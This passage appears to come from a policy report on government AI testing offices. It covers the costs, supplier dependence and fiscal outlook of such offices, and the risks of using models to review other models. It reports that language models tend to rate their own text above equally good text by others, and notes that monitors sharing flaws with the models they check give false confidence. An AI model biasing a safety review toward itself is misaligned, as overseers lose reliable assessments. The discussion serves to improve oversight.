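A model may also rate its maker's work too highly. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models could recognise text they had written and tended to rate it above equally good text by others. This bias could distort a safety review even if nobody intended it. A model may also share the flaws of the model it is examining. Suppose that two tools each miss 20 per cent of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4 per cent. If they miss the same faults, together they still miss 20 per cent, and the second tool only gives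 reviewers false confidence.

Depending on a supplier is risky because either the government or the company can end the arrangement. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year. Six months later, the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. An agency that had built its tests around Claude would have had to rebuild them for reasons unrelated to testing. A company might also withdraw its product, perhaps during a dispute with its regulator.

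A supervisor can reduce these risks by running models with downloadable weights on its own computers, so that no supplier sees its questions, though these models are some months behind the best ones. It can use one company's model to examine another's, keeping in mind that the companies are rivals. It can also plant known faults in some of the material and count how many the tool finds. UK AISI's Inspect software already works with models from different companies. These methods all need staff who can tell when a tool is wrong, so AI is likely to help a competent office far more than one with no experts.

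### Which effects could come soon enough to matter

A fall in share prices could reduce tax revenue within a year. Support for displaced workers could become expensive almost as quickly if companies cut many jobs at once, but the economic figures for 2026 don't show job cuts on that scale. Either lower revenue or higher support costs would make Congress less willing to start a large AI programme, though the government could still afford a $100 million testing office.

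The gains from growth will take longer to arrive. Arnon expects AI to add 0.09 percentage points to productivity growth in 2027, or about $29 billion in output. Since federal revenue is about 17.5 per cent of GDP, the government might collect $5 billion of that. This is tiny compared with the deficit but 500 times CAISI's yearly budget, so even a very weak AI boom could pay for much better oversight if Congress chose to spend the money on it. A boom large enough to pay for an Apollo-sized programme would probably not show up in tax receipts before about 2030.

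Testing offices can use AI sooner than that, and UK AISI has the staff to do so. AI could also let CAISI test more models with its current staff, but CAISI would still need the companies' permission to test them and the administration's permission to publish the results.
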